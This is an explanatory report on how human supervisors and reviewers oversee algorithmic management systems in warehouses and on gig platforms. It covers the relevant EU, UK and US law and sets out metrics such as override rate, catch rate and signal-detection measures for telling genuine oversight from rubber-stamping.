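# How human supervisors behave when they oversee algorithmic management systems

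## What is algorithmic management, and who oversees it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to carry out managers' tasks, such as assigning work, measuring performance, and proposing or imposing discipline. In an Amazon warehouse, a handheld scanner shows a worker which item to fetch next and how long to take. On a ride-hailing platform such as Uber, an app offers drivers their next passenger, and drivers whose ratings drop too far can be deactivated, meaning that the platform suspends or closes the account they need to get work. Warehouse managers still watch the figures on a dashboard, platform staff review some decisions, and the law increasingly requires a human to oversee software that affects people's livelihoods. It is easier to establish that these people are present than whether they correct the software's mistakes or merely pass them on.

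### From ride-hailing to the warehouse

The term "algorithmic management" comes from research on ride-hailing. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) studied how people respond when software takes over a manager's role. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers in the United States, and read driver forums and company announcements. They defined algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" together with the "institutional devices" that support the algorithms in practice, so the term covers the rules and procedures around the software as well as the code.

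Drivers in the study had about 15 seconds to accept a trip. Passengers rated them out of five stars, the app tracked how many requests they accepted, and low figures could lead to a review or immediate deactivation. Lee and colleagues observed that these tools let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Needing fewer managers was part of the purpose, and it left few people to look into any one driver's case.

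Lee and colleagues mentioned warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers as people whose work software was starting to organise. Later researchers studied those workplaces, and the sociologist Alex Wood has reviewed their findings twice. In *Algorithmic Management*, a paper for the European Commission's research centre, Wood (2021) found fully developed systems only in driving and delivery platforms and in logistics firms such as Amazon. In a second review with the same main title, Wood (2024) found that outside platform work, researchers had still mostly studied warehouses, with a few studies of factories and shops.

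Milder forms are now common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, counts any software that fully or partially automates tasks managers traditionally did. Adoption stood at 90% in the United States and averaged 79% in the four European countries, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC). These totals include tools that only give instructions or monitor activity. In Japan, for example, 32% of managers said their firms had monitoring tools and 11% said they had tools for evaluating workers, according to OECD figures. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how often software starts a process that could lead to someone losing their job. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*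 also reports that many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also complained of unclear accountability and of logic they could not easily follow.

### Direction, evaluation and discipline

Researchers usually group the software's tasks into three functions. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) takes these from the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 account of workplace control, which was about assembly lines and company rulebooks.

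Direction means specifying what workers must do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. Amazon's warehouses store goods wherever there is space, so nobody can learn where things are. Drawing on fieldwork in Italy and Britain, Wood describes how a scanner gives workers the location, the route and a time limit, usually about a minute per item.

Evaluation means reviewing work to correct mistakes and identify workers who are falling short. Kellogg and colleagues discuss a large warehouse where a scanner program recorded when a worker was late or searched the wrong bin, and calculated a score from such events. If the score stayed lower than expected, the program alerted a manager to redirect the worker.

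Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers so that they comply. The food-delivery company Deliveroo did this in Germany without a manager having to reprimand anyone. It ranked riders by how often they missed shifts or logged in late. The best-ranked group could book the coming shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, the next group from 1 p.m. and the last from 5 p.m., when the good shifts might already be gone.

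Some of these functions are more automated than others. According to Wood's 2021 review, evaluation is closest to full automation, while managers still handle discipline in most ordinary workplaces. Managers therefore tend to get involved late, after the software has determined what to measure and produced an evaluation.

### How much the system needs a human

To describe how far a system depends on managers, Wood adapted a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom of the scale, software merely assists managers, who have to use their own judgement all the time, or it automates part of their job. Wood keeps the name algorithmic management for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once, and divides these into three levels:

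- In a *conditional* system, managers act when the system prompts them. The system needs their response in order to function, and they can ignore or overrule it.
- A *high* system runs without them. Managers may still review a decision and reverse it, but nothing in normal operation waits for them to do so.
- In a *full* system they could not intervene even if they wanted to. In 2021 Wood treated this as a theoretical end point, a long way from any real workplace.

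Wood placed warehouses and delivery fleets closest to conditional automation, and platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo closest to high automation. In 2024, Wood reported that most documented systems were conditional and that ride-hailing was a rare example of high automation. Human managers therefore remain part of nearly all the systems researchers have described. Even Deliveroo and its competitor Foodora employed dispatchers, who followed riders and orders in real time and stepped in when something went wrong.

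Wood's levels describe what a system asks of managers and permits them to do, so a manager who carries out every prompt and one who rejects a third of them can work with the same conditional system. Both of Wood's reviews quote a study of Amazon in Britain by Kendra Briken and Phil Taylor, who concluded that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". If they are right, a conditional system can depend on managers who never change its decisions.

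### From a scan to a penalty

Tracing a single decision step by step shows where a person could affect the outcome. The best-documented example comes from Amazon's warehouses in France. The French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected them in 2019 and later fined the company €32 million, mainly for monitoring workers too closely. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) and Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on CNIL's ruling, provide enough detail to reconstruct the steps.

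1. **Data.** Every scan leaves a record of what the worker did and when.
2. **Score.** Software turns the records into measures of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. Supervisors could consult 31 days of them.
3. **Flag.** A flag is an automated signal that a worker is too slow, idle or otherwise in breach. Here, ten minutes without a scan counted as "idle time" and appeared as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard.
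4. **Human step.** The supervisor can go and ask what happened, offer help, move the worker to another task, or do nothing.
5. **Penalty.** If idle time built up, or if weekly performance fell by more than 10%, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss whether the worker needed retraining. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed such letters.

The fourth step matters most. Amazon told CNIL that idle time was typically caused by a technical fault, a worker who had not mastered the task and needed support, or an excessive unauthorised break. Only the last of these is misconduct, and a blue bar doesn't show which of them happened, so somebody has to ask. A person could also intervene later, before the letter or a subsequent sanction, but by then the ten minutes are one entry in a weekly total and the worker may not remember them. Amazon announced during the proceedings that it would raise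 the threshold for idle time to 30 minutes. Supervisors would then receive fewer flags, but the change would not affect how they handle each one.

In the United States, the argument has been about whether a human needs to be involved at all. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system* (Lecher, 2019) reported on a letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. The letter concerned a Baltimore warehouse where Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year, around a tenth of the workforce according to CBS News. Technical.ly's *Report Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year* quotes the lawyer as writing that the system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon answered that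 supervisors could override the process and, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, called the idea that software alone fired people "absolutely not true".

The two statements are compatible. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes the process for time off task, Amazon's measure of the minutes in which a worker's scanner records no activity. Managers went out daily to ask workers about unexplained absences, and could stop a warning if they accepted the explanation. After several warnings, according to the letter, the system automatically fired the worker. By this account, the process could proceed without a manager's agreement, but a manager could halt it by objecting. That is closer to Wood's high level than to the conditional level, where he placed warehouses in general.

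An algorithmic management system's default matters a great deal because it determines what happens when the manager does nothing. A supervisor who is too busy to ask about a warning has in effect approved it if the system sends warnings unless somebody stops them, but has delayed it if the system waits for a signature. In both cases, the employer can truthfully say that managers have the power to override.

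Several people may share the supervisor's role. *Amazon.com Services, LLC* (Laws, 2025), a decision by a US administrative law judge, describes the ranks at a Las Vegas warehouse that had more than 4,000 employees in 2021. About 90 people reported to one area manager. Hourly paid process assistants helped run the floor and could see everyone's performance ratings, but they could neither discipline anyone nor recommend it. Human resources staff could approve a documented coaching or a first written warning, and a senior operations manager decided on anything more severe in consultation with them. The case shows that the authority to punish can rest with people far removed from those who saw what happened. It concerned a worker's conduct and complaints, so it does not show how these ranks handled scanner flags.

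### Three kinds of overseer

The people who might correct the software fall into three groups, which differ in how close they are to the worker, what they know and what they can do.

A *supervisor* is a manager or team leader who directs workers on site and uses the system's outputs. Supervisors can see a jammed conveyor or a worker in tears, and they can ask questions on the spot. Their power to act on a flag varies, as the Las Vegas ranks suggest, and the software itself may have reduced that power. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that such systems can strengthen management as a whole while taking power and discretion away from individual managers.

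A *reviewer* is a platform employee or contractor who checks automated decisions about workers remotely, usually case by case. Reviewers seldom know the worker and rely largely on the trips, ratings, complaints and messages the platform has stored. They can still have considerable power, because a reviewer with the right permissions can restore a driver's income. How much reviewing goes on is disputed. Uber told a court that people had manually reviewed its deactivations of British drivers, but when Wood wrote in 2021 the company had not yet disclosed how those reviews worked. Dispatchers at food-delivery companies fit neither description neatly, because they work remotely, like reviewers, but deal with riders during the job.

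A *designated overseer* is a person an organisation formally assigns to carry out the human oversight that a law requires. The role need not match any existing job. An employer might choose a shift manager who knows the workers, or a compliance officer in another city who sees only summaries. We can therefore infer little from the designation alone about how close the overseer is to the workers or how much information they have. Formal authority to reverse a decision is of little use to an overseer who never learns that the decision was wrong.

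### Contesting or ratifying

For all three groups, the question is whether overseers contest the system's decisions or ratify them. Overseers contest a decision when they examine it on its merits and, if it seems wrong, change it or press for a change. The supervisor who walks over to the idle worker, finds a dead scanner battery and stops the warning has contested the decision. Overseers ratify a decision when they confirm it without any examination that could have changed it. A supervisor who reads the worker the number of idle minutes and hands over the letter has ratified the flag, even if the flag is correct.

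A supervisor who agrees with the software is not necessarily ratifying its decision. The supervisor may look into the ten minutes, find that the worker had gone for a smoke, and let the warning stand. The records would look the same if the supervisor had never asked, which is one reason researchers who want to tell the two cases apart have to watch supervisors at work or talk to them at length.

Most of the fieldwork concerns ordinary supervisors, not people appointed under a legal duty. The studies that Wood surveyed in 2024 describe managers, supervisors and team leaders who oversee the software because they were already running the shift. How well the findings apply to designated overseers will depend on whom employers appoint. If employers give the same shift manager an additional title, the existing evidence applies almost directly. The studies of warehouse supervisors are a much weaker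 guide to what a trained specialist with time to investigate and no productivity target would do.

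## What does the law require of a human overseer?

Three European Union laws shape the job of a designated overseer. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through an app. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, and the AI Act regulates certain uses of artificial intelligence, including managing workers. Only the Platform Work Directive unconditionally requires a human to decide whether someone loses their work, and it does not cover ordinary warehouse employees.

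### Oversight under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) applies to digital labour platforms. These are companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. The directive's rules on algorithmic management protect both employed and self-employed couriers. The oversight rules cover decisions "taken or supported" by software, so a platform can't avoid them by having staff approve the software's recommendations.

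Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. It must send information on the evaluation to the workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for it.

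Such an evaluation can catch mistakes that case-by-case review would miss. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). A reviewer checking one rider's ranking might have found that the software had applied its rule correctly, and missed that the rule itself was unlawful.

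The platform must also assign enough people to this work. They need the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. Reviewers may need that protection because those who keep restoring accounts may annoy managers who want fewer fraud losses. Article 10 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, so platforms, and later perhaps courts, will have to work out how many people are "sufficient".

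The strictest rule, at the end of Article 10, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform that deactivates workers automatically breaks this rule, even if it has an effective appeals process.

The sentence does not specify what taking a decision involves. On a literal reading, a reviewer who clicks "confirm" on a hundred suspensions an hour has taken a hundred decisions. A court could reasonably expect more, because the competence and authority that Article 10 requires would be pointless if nobody had to use them. But the article guarantees these only to the people the platform charges with "oversight and evaluation", and it does not require the person who signs a deactivation to be one of them. A platform might appoint a small, well-protected oversight team and leave the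 daily deactivations to contractors who could lose their jobs for disagreeing too often. National legislation could close this gap.

### Reasons, review and time limits

Article 11 of the European Union's Directive gives workers several ways to find out about a decision and challenge it:

- **Explanation.** Workers can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and the platform must give it without undue delay. They must also have access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts with them.
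- **Written reasons.** For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must state its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- **Review.** Workers, or representatives acting for them, can ask the platform to review the decision. It must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
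- **Correction.** If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it. Where correction is impossible, it must offer adequate compensation.

The last two time limits can conflict. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but on a literal reading it had to correct the decision by 15 March. The duty to correct applies whether or not the worker complains, which suggests that a platform should look for its own mistakes before a worker requests a review.

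Such mistakes aren't rare, though their frequency is hard to establish. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, where the Directive doesn't apply, nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

Article 11 excludes people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediation services. Some self-employed platform workers may therefore have no right to a review under the Directive. The rule that a human must take the decision has no such exclusion.

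Data protection authorities enforce the oversight and review rules to the extent that they concern data protection. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum, which is the higher of €20 million and 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Four states met the deadline

Governments have to transpose a directive, which means writing its requirements into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver that Haász cites in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had complied with parts of the Directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. Roughly ten other states had finished consulting employers and unions or had published a work plan.

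The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three states, not including Lithuania. Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not even published a draft. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had conceded that it would be late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, had urged the government to present a bill in time. Poland also missed the deadline, according to Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026).

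On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take them to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing a whistleblower directive late. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), Stawiska reported unions' warnings that some countries planned to use transposition to weaken existing labour law.

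The delay affects the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU. Under the Court's case law, a worker generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't impose an obligation that national law doesn't contain. For now, a courier in Berlin or Paris who wants a human to reconsider a deactivation depends mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

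### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not need national legislation to take effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job or a platform account clearly qualifies as such an effect. A single instruction to fetch the next item from a shelf almost certainly does not, and it is less clear whether a formal warning does.

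An organisation may still take such decisions by software alone, but only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so once a human takes part in the decision, the worker loses the article's rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. An employer therefore has good reason to put someone between the software and the worker. If any human involvement were enough, the cheapest way to comply would be to pay someone to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.

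In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. A supervisor who signs forty warning letters without reading them would fail this test. A manager would probably also fail it if the system sends a warning unless somebody stops it and the manager didn't look at the case.

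Proving this is difficult for the worker, because the employer holds the records of who opened the file, for how long and with what result. Some workers have managed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's deactivations was little more than symbolic. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. But Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which draws on experts in ten member states, found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced.

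### What the SCHUFA judgment added

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered another way a human can be present without deciding much. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions.

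The Court disagreed in case C-634/21, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, nobody would be answerable under Article 22, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank could say that a human employee had made it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation has to respect it even if nobody complains.

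The argument applies fairly easily to work. Suppose an outside vendor scores drivers for likely fraud, and a platform's reviewers deactivate nearly everyone above a certain score. The score may then count as the decision, whatever the reviewers believe about their own role. Lawyers therefore have reason to examine how reviewers behave over hundreds of cases, as well as what happened in the one before the court.

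How far the judgment applies within a single company is less certain. The Court was concerned with a gap in protection that arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it, whereas an employer that does both is already answerable for the whole process. The Court also did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A supervisor who starts with the software's productivity figure but regularly asks workers for their explanation, and sometimes accepts it, probably does not rely on the figure heavily enough to meet that test.

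### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording. The proposal to amend the GDPR, often called the data omnibus, is still under negotiation. It is easily confused with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and became law in July 2026.

The Commission published that proposal in November 2025. It wanted to turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them, and to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The second change would have helped employers considerably, since a human could take almost any decision about a worker. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon a prohibition that had limited exceptions.

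Member states seem to have had doubts as well. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two can begin negotiating a final text only after that.

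### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and attaches detailed duties to them. The list of high-risk uses covers platform workers as well as employees, and includes systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a program that scores individual workers usually does.

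Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the software, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

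Article 26 concerns the deployer, which in a workplace is normally the employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. A company that builds its own warehouse software, as Amazon does, can be both provider and deployer.

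These articles come close to defining the designated overseer, but in some respects they require less than the Platform Work Directive. They ensure that an overseer can reverse a dismissal the software recommends, but they don't require a human to make the decision in the first place. They also don't specifically protect an overseer whose employer resents being contradicted, so a shift manager with formal authority under Article 26 might still hesitate to use it every day.

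None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For employment systems the new date is 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explain. Under the Act, systems already on the market by then generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. An employer that installs a productivity tracker in early 2027 and leaves it much as it is could avoid the oversight duties for years.

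Much workplace software may not count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from data how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that raises a flag after ten minutes without a scan, for example, only follows such a rule. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the tools in an OECD survey of algorithmic management were not AI. The same survey found that 67% of firms in the United States used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe.

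### Who is protected by what

Two people can therefore have quite different rights even when similar software directs their work. The table compares two workers in the EU, a courier who works through a platform and a directly employed warehouse worker.

| Law | What it requires of the human | Platform courier | Warehouse employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A human takes any decision to suspend or terminate; overseers have authority to override and protection from dismissal | Covered, once the member state has transposed it; some self-employed people lack the right to review | Not covered |
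| GDPR, Article 22 | Genuine human involvement, or else one of three exceptions with safeguards | Covered now, for decisions with significant effects | Covered now, for decisions with significant effects |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent, trained overseer who is able to override | From 2 December 2027, if the software is high-risk AI and no grace period applies | From 2 December 2027, if the software is high-risk AI and no grace period applies |
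| National labour law | Varies; often the employer must justify a dismissal | Covered if the courier is legally an employee | Covered |

Unlike many couriers, the warehouse worker is an employee and can usually challenge a dismissal before a labour court, where the employer has to defend its reasons. In some countries a works council, an elected body of employees, also has a say beforehand. But labour law mostly concerns the dismissal itself and gives a worker less help with the months of flags, targets and informal warnings before it. The GDPR doesn't fill this gap, because a system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets, as Aloisi and De Stefano argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026).

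They want the EU to guarantee independent human review in ordinary employment through a planned Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Adoption would only start the legislative process, so a warehouse worker would not benefit soon.

### Britain and the United States

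Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but has since loosened them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software alone make significant decisions, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. For a worker, this means a human may get involved only after the decision is made, and only if the worker asks.

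Under the same Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that the EU has left to guidelines and courts. Ministers can issue regulations about what counts as meaningful. Pannini and Benassi note in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026) that Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's oversight duties and relies on general principles that each sector's regulator applies. In their research on British call centres, workers felt less negative about AI scoring where managers could correct its mistakes and workers could challenge their scores.

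American states have mostly regulated quotas rather than the people who oversee the systems. California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, has applied since 2022. Employers must describe each quota to workers in writing, and can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Workers who believe a quota has kept them from doing either can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. A supervisor in these states may have to disregard a flag because the quota behind it is unlawful, but California's law doesn't require anyone to examine a flag before the worker is penalized.

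Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline or discharge, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. It doesn't require a human to review these decisions. California's Senate Bill 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

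Regulations that California's privacy regulator completed in September 2025 give workers rights to notice and information, and in some cases a right to opt out, when technology replaces human decision-making on matters such as pay, work assignments or dismissal. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a human is involved in the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. To qualify, a warehouse manager who can read the dashboard and has the power to cancel a warning must also find out what happened.

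## How can one tell real oversight from ratification?

The override rate, the share of all the system's decisions that the overseer changes, is the easiest evidence for an employer to produce, but it proves little by itself. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it. A high rate may come from careful investigation, or from a supervisor who dismisses flags against friends, or against everyone to keep a busy shift fully staffed.

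Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgement. One can't tell whether they did without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that frequent corrections don't prove good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates.

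### Two supervisors with the same override rate

Suppose a warehouse system raises 1,000 flags in a month and 150 of them are wrong, perhaps because a scanner failed or the worker was helping a colleague. Supervisor A clears 50 flags at random. Supervisor B asks around and also clears 50 flags, 45 of which were wrong. Both supervisors have an override rate of 5%.

They differ in their catch rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer corrects. Since 15% of all flags are wrong, about 15% of the flags that A clears will be wrong too, so A corrects seven or eight of the 150 wrong flags.

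| | Wrong flags among 1,000 | Flags cleared | Wrong flags cleared | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 150 | 50 | 7.5 on average | 5% | 5% |
| Supervisor B | 150 | 50 | 45 | 5% | 30% |
| Perfect overseer of a more accurate system | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, the company has bought better software that raises only 10 wrong flags. An overseer who corrects every mistake and nothing else now overrides 1% of decisions and looks the most passive of the three. If a regulator required an override rate of at least 5%, this overseer would have to clear 40 correct flags to comply.

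B is clearly better than A but still misses 105 wrongly flagged workers. The catch rate can also mislead, because a supervisor who clears all 1,000 flags without looking catches every wrong one. We therefore also need to know how many correct flags each supervisor clears. A clears about 5% of the 850 correct flags, and B clears five, or 0.6%.

### How much checking fits into ten hours

Suppose the supervisor has ten hours in the month to review all 1,000 flags. That leaves 36 seconds per flag, which is enough to read a dashboard entry but not to find the worker and ask what happened.

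If a proper inquiry takes five minutes, a supervisor can complete 120 in ten hours. If the supervisor picks those 120 flags at random, about 18 will be wrong, so the catch rate can't exceed 12% on average, even with perfect judgement. Investigating all 1,000 would take more than 83 hours. To catch more in ten hours, the supervisor has to guess well about which flags to investigate, for instance by starting with an aisle where scanners often lose their connection.

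Time per case is therefore most useful for ruling out real oversight. A long review is weaker evidence of it, since a file can sit open while the reviewer does something else. Short reviews are sometimes adequate because some checks are quicker than others. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

It also helps to know what the organisation rewards. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to identify people who supposedly owed money. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

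### Ability to detect and readiness to intervene

An overseer may leave a wrong flag in place because they didn't notice the mistake, or because they noticed something odd and decided not to act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to distinguish *sensitivity*, how well someone can detect errors, from *response bias*, how readily someone reports an error given a certain amount of evidence.

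Both can be calculated from two rates, using the standard formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI output. H, the catch rate, is the share of wrong flags that the overseer clears, and F is the share of correct flags that the overseer clears. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

Sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

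Response bias: c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

A d′ of zero means the overseer can't tell wrong flags from correct ones, and a higher c means more reluctance to intervene. Supervisor A has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 1.6, while Supervisor B has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 1.5. The two are almost equally reluctant, so nearly all of B's advantage comes from recognising mistakes better.

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution*, how reluctant an overseer should be to intervene depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving a wrong flag in place and clearing a correct one are equally bad, B should intervene when the evidence is at least 850/150, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a wrong flag as from a correct one. Someone with B's ability who followed this rule would catch about 55% of the wrong flags and clear about 3% of the correct ones. B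 catches only 30% of the wrong flags, so B is too reluctant to intervene even by this standard.

If penalising an innocent worker is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the same supervisor should catch about 90% of wrong flags and accept clearing about 24% of correct ones. An employer that loses output and a worker who may lose a job will probably disagree about that ratio, so calling an overseer "too reluctant" is partly a judgement about how much each side's losses matter.

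Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people find a smaller share of targets when targets appear in, say, 2% of images instead of 50%. They also become less willing to report that a target is there. An overseer may therefore miss a larger share of the wrong flags in the system that makes only 10 than in a worse system.

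All these calculations assume that we know which flags are wrong. A flag caused by a dead scanner battery is easier to classify than one that accurately records ten idle minutes but rests on a target that few people could meet. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that their approach can cover unfairness as well as inaccuracy, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. An employer that counts only technical faults as errors could report an excellent catch rate while its supervisors enforce an unreasonable target.

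*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process down further. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able and willing to act on it. A suitable intervention must also exist. A failure at any of these points appears in the records the same way, as a flag that nobody overrode.

### Decision logs

Logs cover every decision the system records, which interviews cannot do. In its guidance *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. An auditor can then check whether the reasons fit the facts or whether a reviewer has pasted the same sentence into every file. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator took the view that decisions might count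 as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

But a log rarely records what the right decision was. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) analysed the city's register of ride-hailing deactivations. Alleged use of fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% so far in 2026. The register doesn't separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so the increase could reflect more fraud, stricter rules or more false accusations.

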